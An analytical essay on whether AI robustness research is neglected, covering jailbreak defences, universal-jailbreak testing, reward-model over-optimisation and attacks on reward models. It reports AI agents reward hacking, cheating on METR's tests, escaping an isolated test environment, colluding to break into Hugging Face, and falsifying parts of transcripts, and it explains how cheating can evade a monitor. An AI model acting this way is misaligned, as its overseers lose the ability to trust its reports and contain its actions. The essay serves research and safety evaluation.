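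### Published defences against stronger attackers

Academic defences have done much worse. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks or prompt injections, adapting their attacks to each one. They bypassed most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the papers that introduced them had reported near-zero attack success rates.

The earlier tests were weak because they mostly reused a fixed list of old attacks. For example, two of the defences rely on carefully worded instructions to the model. Attacks from the standard list succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while a search that adjusted to each defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. In a competition, over 500 participants found 265 successful attacks on one defence and 178 on the other.

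The attackers always had plenty of computing power, and their access ranged from the model's full weights to only its written replies, depending on the defence. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, and didn't measure how much an attack would cost a criminal.

"The Attacker Moves Second" describes the testing of language-model defences as strictly worse than the testing of image-classifier defences was ten years earlier. Schwinn and colleagues had doubted that anyone would check language-model defences as thoroughly as outsiders once checked image defences. The paper partly answers that doubt, but testing just 12 defences took employees of three leading developers, several academics and a public competition. This suggests that people who can test defences properly are still scarce, although many people propose them.

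### How long an expert needs

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its specialists take to find a universal jailbreak, and they have found one for every system the institute has tested. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. In tests for biological misuse, the first model took 10 minutes of expert time to jailbreak, because a publicly known method worked. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and needed a new method. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

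Later results for hacking are similar. In 2026 the institute found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. Developing it took six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute couldn't confirm how well the final version worked. The security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's documentation, reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's release, some within hours. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks, and the institute expected more testing to find similar ones.

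Automation may shorten these times. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published a technique that generates universal jailbreaks automatically, even against the best-defended systems.

Whether all this counts as progress depends on the standard. Rando and colleagues see no real progress, and the institute's results support that view if the aim is a model that a determined expert can't break. Such an attacker still succeeds, even if it takes seven hours instead of 10 minutes. But the extra hours greatly help a developer that wants time to notice an attack and close the account, and they also greatly help the public if most would-be attackers are amateurs. For severe misuse, slowing attackers down seems the more relevant standard, provided that the developer is watching for attacks.

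The institute found that models' general ability explained less than 10% of the differences in how well they resisted attacks in a public competition. It concludes that the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into them.

### What companies pay for

The leading developers tend to guard against rare catastrophes more than embarrassing answers, though one would expect companies to do the opposite. The institute's testers find it much harder to get models to help with biological misuse than to produce other forbidden content. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, a speaker from the institute describes models that look robust in the developer's own report, but people on Twitter post toxic output from them soon after release.

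Catastrophic misuse of biology, probably the threat that safety-motivated people have worried about most, now gets some of the best protection in the industry. This is partly because of commitments such as Anthropic's safety policy. Biology is also easier to filter than cybersecurity, because few ordinary customers need to know how to grow a dangerous virus, while many programmers have good reasons to ask about security flaws.

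Commercial demand is clearest for preventing theft through agents, because the business that buys an agent is the one harmed if the agent follows a hidden instruction and sends the business's files to a stranger. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections in its internal tests, up from 96.23%, which cut the failure rate by a factor of about 18.

Those tests came from GPT-Red, the same kind of attacker that OpenAI used in training. The model may still fail against a new kind of attacker, as KataGo did in the Go experiments when it learned to beat the adversaries it had met and then lost to a new one. Even at the reported rate, someone who plants 1,000 hidden instructions has about an 88% chance of at least one success, if each has an independent 0.21% chance of working. But customers will keep demanding better protection whatever safety-motivated people do,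 so a safety-motivated researcher who joins this work adds little that another security engineer wouldn't.

### What companies leave out

A catastrophe would harm many people who never bought the product, so a company's incentive to prevent one depends on its reputation, its policies and the law. Some companies have responded much less than others. In the week of 13 July 2026, Timm and colleagues attacked four leading models. They used 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from public sources, and tried 1,000 random combinations, then 500 that experts put together. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five subjects.

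| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The zeros are weaker evidence of robustness than they seem. Finding no working combination in 1,000 random tries is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%. The building blocks can form more than 100 million combinations, so up to 300,000 of them could still work. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies. They found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 either, although the UK institute had found one in six hours. OpenAI may have fixed that weakness in between. The toolkit measures resistance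 to low-effort, widely known attacks, and a model that passes can still be jailbroken by an expert.

The failures are much more informative. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the work, every weakness FAR.AI found has a known defence that some other developer already uses. FAR.AI has an interest in the subject because it tests safeguards and campaigns for better ones, and it had earlier tested versions of Anthropic's filters. But all four models faced the same attacks, and the difference between 385 successes and none is far too large for a small bias to explain.

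The problem for these models is that companies make too little use of existing defences. Inventing a better filter won't help if the company hasn't installed the existing kind. The final version of Anthropic's filter adds so little to the cost of running a model that expense is no longer a good excuse for going without one. Grok improved only in biology, where the experts found ten universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. The number in every other subject stayed about the same or rose. Someone who publicised such comparisons, or got a government to require a minimum standard from its suppliers, might do more for safety here than someone who invented a new defence.

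An attacker who fails with one model can try another, so overall protection depends on the least-defended model that is capable enough to help. This limits how much good a researcher can do by strengthening the best-defended model.

There is still little independent testing. Until recently each company described its safeguards in its own way, usually by comparing a new model with its predecessor. Cunningham and colleagues name three outside bodies that tested versions of their system: the British institute, its American counterpart and FAR.AI. Companies have hardly any reason to pay for public tests that rank them below a competitor, though they do have a reason to pay for private tests that help them fix faults.

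The standard tests also have large gaps. Iyer and colleagues sorted attacks into 24 types by the attacker's goal and the layer of defence the attack gets round. HarmBench and the two main tests for agents together cover at most six of these types. The two agent tests cover the same two types, and HarmBench covers neither. None of the three covers attacks meant to make a service unusable or ruinously expensive, although researchers have published attacks that make a model produce 46 times as much text. Such attacks threaten revenue more than lives, so companies will probably develop tests for them themselves.

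Open-weight models are the most neglected part of the subject relative to their importance, because companies have little commercial reason to stop users from removing the safeguards. Researchers have tried to make these models tamper-resistant, but the UK AI Security Institute sees only limited progress, even in exploratory academic work. The institute cites early evidence that leaving dangerous material out of the training data can help, but it does not know how precise this filtering can be.

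The institute also estimates that open models are only four to eight months behind the best private ones. If that holds for dangerous abilities, a filter on a private model delays unfiltered access to the same ability by less than a year. That delay is useful because it gives governments and hospitals time to prepare, but its short length limits what better filters can achieve.

### What outsiders can do

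An outsider doesn't need special access to attack a commercial model. FAR.AI's toolkit drew mostly on published ideas, and the people who beat Anthropic's demonstration could only send messages to the model. Published defences and open-weight models are even easier to attack, since a researcher can inspect everything. She can also build defences on open-weight models, and a university could afford to run a probe. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, would need about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate filter.

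Some questions require a company's cooperation. Only the developer can see how often a filter interrupts real customers, or which of several layers blocked an attack. An outsider who repeatedly attempts attacks may also lose her account. Anthropic's current biology bounty is open only to people the company has accepted, because participants receive the dangerous questions. FAR.AI held back some of its attacks and sent the full transcripts only to the companies concerned. That was responsible, but it makes the results harder for other researchers to check.

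A job at a government institute or an established testing group removes some of these obstacles, because developers let these organisations examine systems before release. These jobs suit people who are good at breaking defences, and such people are hard to replace. Safety-motivated researchers elsewhere would probably add more by working on open-weight models or better public tests than by publishing another jailbreak for a model whose developer already pays people to find them.

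## Whether reward models and other AI overseers are still neglected

Companies pay for work on jailbreaks because outsiders attack their products every day. Outsiders can rarely send anything to a reward model, which a developer mostly uses in-house to score answers during training. The attack on it comes from the training run itself, so the usual commercial and military reasons for funding robustness apply less directly. If any part of robustness research still depends on safety-motivated people, it could well be the work on reward models.

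### How training becomes an attack

The human judgements behind a reward model are usually comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. Once the reward model has learned from them, developers train the language model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big]-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

$R(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many prompts and answers. The language model in training is $\pi$, and $\pi_0$ is the same model before this training. The KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far $\pi$'s choice of answers has moved from $\pi_0$'s, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the developer penalises that movement.

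The model that maximises this expression gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\lambda}$. Suppose one in 1,000 answers from the starting model contains a trick that makes the reward model score it one point too high, and all the other answers score the same. After training, the trick would appear in about 0.7% of answers with $\lambda = 0.5$, 13% with $\lambda = 0.2$, and 96% with $\lambda = 0.1$.

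Training itself rewards the trick, so nobody has to intend it, and *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* rates the method as high-risk for that reason. Real training only approximates the ideal solution and can't reinforce a trick the model never tries. But an agent that works for hours with a computer tries far more things than a chatbot writing one paragraph, so it will find more tricks.

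### Measuring over-optimisation

Over-optimisation means training so hard against a reward model that the answers get worse while their scores keep rising. Measuring it directly would take a huge number of human judgements, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton, all at OpenAI, used a large reward model in place of humans. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used most of those labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

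One way to optimise is best-of-$n$ sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ answers. For this method the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}$$

$R$ is the gold score, set to zero for the starting model, and $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from that model. The constant $\alpha$ is how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ is how fast the proxy's errors reduce the gain.

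With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the gold score rises to a peak of 2.5 at $d = 5$ and falls back to zero by $d = 10$, where the model is no better than it was before optimisation. The proxy's score keeps rising throughout, so someone watching only that score would not see the decline.

For best-of-$n$, the KL divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. Reaching $d = 5$ would therefore take about 200 billion answers per prompt, so the invented values describe an unusually sound reward model. Gao and colleagues chose their formula using data with $n$ up to 1,000, where $d$ is about 2.4. It still held when they tested it with $n$ up to 60,000, where $d$ is about 3.2.

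Reinforcement learning followed a similar law, $R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$. It moved the model much further from its starting point for the same improvement, so KL divergences aren't comparable between the two methods. Penalising the divergence didn't help. It had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warned that this could depend on their settings.

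It matters that the gold score falls instead of levelling off. Suppose the proxy's score were the gold score plus random noise, with both normally distributed and equally variable. An answer that the proxy scored two points above average would then have an expected gold score one point above average. Choosing high-scoring answers would raise the gold score by less than the proxy indicated, but would not be expected to lower it. A falling gold score therefore means either that the noise is very different from this or that the proxy has systematic faults which optimisation finds. Such faults make over-optimisation a robustness problem as well as a matter of imprecise measurement.

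Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on people's preferences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods over-optimise too. It also reports that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning fits them well when GPT-4's judgements are used in place of the gold score.

Better data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much true improvement a set of human comparisons can support. Their upper limit is

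$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows, $M$ is the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ is the spread in the true quality of answers, and $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With $p = 0.1$, going from 10,000 comparisons to 10 million raises the limit set by the data from $3.9\sigma$ to $5.4\sigma$. A thousand times as much labelling buys 38% more improvement.

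Aouad and colleagues at MIT tested the pattern with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The pattern explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. The theory assumes that the developer picks comparisons without any information about which answers are good. Adversarial training breaks that assumption because the developer deliberately collects answers that fool the reward model, so the limit doesn't directly apply.

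### Rewording the answers

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, tested ten leading reward models on small changes that shouldn't affect which of two answers is better. The team worked at Meta and MIT, with some funding from the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab. They altered pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard test, in 28 ways, such as paraphrasing them, adding typos or putting ten quotation marks on each side. Changing only the format of answers to mathematics problems could cut accuracy from over 95% to 73%, and some other changes pushed it below 50%, worse than chance.

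Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores, by adding a penalty to the usual error:

$$\big(R(x,y)-s\big)^2+\gamma\,\big(R(x,y)-R(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

Here $s$ is the score the answer should get, $\tilde y$ is a paraphrase of the answer, and $\gamma$ sets the size of the penalty. The table compares the resulting reward model with one trained in the ordinary way.

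| Type of question | Ordinary model, original pairs | Ordinary model, altered pairs | Paraphrase-trained model, original pairs | Paraphrase-trained model, altered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Harder chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |

The new model did better on altered pairs in every subject except safety, which covers when to refuse a request. Wu and colleagues suspect that their training data contained no safety examples. They also got better answers when they used the model to choose among 64 candidates. A developer who looked mainly at product quality might therefore not notice that the reward model had become slightly worse at recognising when to refuse.

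Developers also use ordinary language models as judges by showing them two answers and asking which is better. Three of the ten models worked this way, and they were about as brittle as the others. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) found the same weakness in models that judge whether a robot has carried out an instruction. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Scout, one kind of rewording flipped the verdict on more than half of the robot's attempts, though both models are fairly old by now. Models trained specifically to give rewards were much steadier, and size alone didn't fix the problem.

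### Training an attacker

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) built an attack that targeted a particular reward model, which none of those changes did. They worked at the chipmaker NVIDIA and the Georgia Institute of Technology.

Their method, Adv-RM, uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to fool a reward model. The difficulty is knowing when it has succeeded, because a high score could simply mean a good answer. Bukharin and colleagues therefore added a second reward model and paid the attacker

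$$R_1(x,y) - w\,R_2(x,y)$$

where $R_1$ is the target's score, $R_2$ is the second model's score, and $w$ is usually greater than 1. The attacker gets this reward only if the target rates the answer above the starting model's average. An answer that the target likes and the second model hates is probably bad, and probably unlike anything in the target's training data.

The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models, the largest of which had 340 billion parameters. The answers that fooled them included text with no punctuation and text with random words in the middle.

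Bukharin and colleagues also compared attacks in a set-up like Gao's, which treats a gold model's ratings as correct. In the stricter version of the test, an attack counted as successful only if the target rated the answer above average while the gold model rated it among the very worst.

| Source of the answers | Success rate on 128 test prompts |
|---|---|
| Adv-RM | 100% |
| Textfooler, which swaps words for synonyms | 0% |
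| StyleAdv, which changes the style of a text | 0% |
| Ordinary training, continued for three times the best length | 1.3% |

Textfooler and StyleAdv come from mainstream research on text classifiers. Their failure suggests that little mainstream work on attacks carries over to reward models, although the idea of adversarial training clearly does. The last row is somewhat reassuring. Ordinary training found far fewer of these failures than a dedicated attacker did, because it isn't designed to find the worst possible answer. Adv-RM's success rate therefore overstates the danger of over-optimisation, at least for short answers and a model with 8 billion parameters.

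To defend the reward model, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of the successful attacks to its training data, marked as the worse answer in each pair, and retrained it from scratch. After two rounds, the attack stopped working. Language models could then train for three times as many steps before they began to exploit the new reward model. The team trained a fresh attacker against each version, which is a fairer test than reusing old attacks. But every attacker used the same method, so a different kind of attack might still succeed, as one did against KataGo.

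The date of this work is evidence of neglect. As far as Bukharin and colleagues knew, nobody had attacked reward models like this before 2025. Amodei and colleagues had suggested adversarial training for them in 2016 but hadn't tried it. Over those nine years, researchers wrote thousands of papers about image classifiers. But employees of a chipmaker and a university eventually did the work, so it didn't depend on a safety nonprofit.

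### What developers have reason to fix

A company that trains its chatbot against a faulty reward model gets a worse chatbot, so developers have a direct reason to pay for better reward models. This helps explain why OpenAI, Meta and NVIDIA employees produced so much of the research. OpenAI says that it works constantly against reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the task as intended, and that it has patched the vast majority of the cases it has observed.

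Developers may also get some robustness without trying. Gao and colleagues found that larger proxy reward models led to higher gold scores, and companies will build larger reward models anyway. They also found that a language model with 6 billion parameters exploited the reward model no more than one with 1.2 billion did. If both patterns continued, the problem would shrink as models grew. But Adv-RM still worked against NVIDIA's own 340-billion-parameter reward model, and two sizes of language model are too few to establish a trend.

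The best argument that neglect remains is that companies may not notice some faults in their overseers. If a reward model overrates long answers, customers complain and the company fixes it. But if a scorer gives full marks to a coding agent that copies a hidden answer and presents it as its own work, the agent's scores go up and the training appears to be going well. The company will fix the fault if it finds out, but until then the training rewards the agent for hiding the copying.

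After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI found that an agent in one training task had reached the program it was supposed to recreate, copied it and earned a reward. When OpenAI reviewed its records, it found that cheating had become more common during the training runs that contributed to the attack. Usually the model had found answers on public websites or in a project's version history. OpenAI adds that users sometimes want shortcuts, so it can be hard to decide which ones to penalise.

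Customers care about agents that fake their results, so companies will eventually address the problem. But OpenAI carried out its most thorough review only after its agents had broken into another company. Safety-motivated researchers would add something if they could find such faults earlier than companies do in response to the market.

Fixing visible faults can also make hidden ones harder to find. Suppose a model cheats in 10% of its runs and a monitor catches 80% of those, so the developer sees cheating in 8% of runs. After more training, the developer sees it in only 1%. The model may now cheat in 1.25% of runs, with the monitor still catching 80% of them. Or it may still cheat in 10% of runs, but have learned ways of cheating that the monitor catches only a tenth of the time. The developer sees the same 1% in both cases, and the immediate effect on sales is also the same.

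### A test with three answers

METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often exploited faults in the tests or used strategies the task forbade. METR detected this behaviour at a higher rate than in any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up.

| How METR treats the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
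|---|---|---|
| Counts it as failure, the usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts it as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR doesn't consider any of them a robust measurement. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

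A perfect cheating detector would have shown which attempts to exclude, but it couldn't have produced a single number, because an attempt that ends in cheating doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task honestly. Tests without exploitable faults would have shown this, so the main defect was in the tasks. METR notes that the wording of the tasks and prompts can also affect how often a model cheats.

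METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, since this suggested that OpenAI would also have noticed something worse. It said it could become more worried if future models showed much less of this behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It credited OpenAI with not training against the model's written reasoning, because such training would have put pressure on the model to hide its intentions.

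### What motivated the July attack

A month later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in for their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is the researcher who argued that developers could prevent misuse without robust models. OpenAI did not pay them, but it could remove non-public information from the report.

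About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack was aimed mainly at learning how the test's automated scorer worked, and less at stealing the answers. Within hours the agents had found a general way to produce the final answers the test required. But they expected the scorer to read the record of their work as well, and to reject improperly obtained answers. They put enormous effort into defeating this check, which the scorer didn't make.

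Many of the agents had tasks with no solution. According to OpenAI, no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 tasks made up 93% of the ones that the agents discussed with each other, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

The impossible tasks show a limit to what robustness can do. Hendrycks and Woodside wrote in 2022 that if a scorer is hard enough to game, an optimiser will do better by pursuing the real objective. This is true only when honest work has some chance of success. On an impossible task, honest work scores nothing, so any chance of fooling the scorer, however small, gives a higher expected score. The agents looked for information about the scorer because they already thought it was strict, so a stricter one might have made them try harder to fool it.

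### Whether better overseers would have prevented it

A more robust scorer in the test itself would probably not have stopped the attack, but more robust scoring during training might have made it less likely. OpenAI says training had rewarded agents for getting round obstacles in ways the company hadn't intended, and that this behaviour became more common as training continued. A scorer that recognised such behaviour and withheld the reward would have given the agents less practice at it. Nobody knows how much difference this would have made, since OpenAI hasn't trained the same model separately with each kind of scorer.

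The more immediate faults were in the tasks and the containment. OpenAI had unintentionally given its agents impossible tasks. Its isolated environment relied on shared software with unknown security flaws, which the agents used to reach the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about unusual network activity from an earlier run of the same test, and the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop it.

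OpenAI also had an AI overseer that might have helped, but it wasn't running. In preliminary experiments after the attack, the system that reviews risky actions in OpenAI's coding product would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. These are OpenAI's own results, on an incident it already understood, but they suggest that using the existing overseer would have helped more than making it more robust.

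An overseer also needs an accurate record of what an agent did. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. If agents altered those logs, even a monitor with perfect judgement could reach the wrong verdict, so protecting an overseer partly requires ordinary computer security.

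METR has recorded 44 incidents in which leading companies' agents did things their users hadn't wanted, escaped from a test environment or made up results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to have access to the models and their training data.

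### Where a newcomer could add most

Making reward models more accurate on ordinary questions is the part of this subject that companies are most likely to pay for anyway. Research on this is much newer than research on image classifiers, so a newcomer's work would count for more under the formula for diminishing returns. But a commercial lab would probably do much the same work a year or two later.

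Companies have weaker reasons to find out which scoring errors train a model to hide what it did. An outsider could study this on a small scale by adapting Gao's design so that the gold model scores everything an agent did, while the proxy scores only the agent's final report. They could then measure how quickly training the agent against the proxy increased misleading reports, and whether adversarial training of the proxy reduced those reports or only changed their form. A university group could afford to try this, because Aouad and colleagues used proxies with between 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, and several of the reward models that Bukharin and colleagues attacked can be downloaded.

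Such an experiment can't show how often the problem occurs in the largest training runs. Wijk and colleagues needed OpenAI's permission, its staff's time and more than a thousand private transcripts to study a few days of one incident. Work on questions like theirs is limited by access as well as by the number of researchers, so one more researcher without access would add little.
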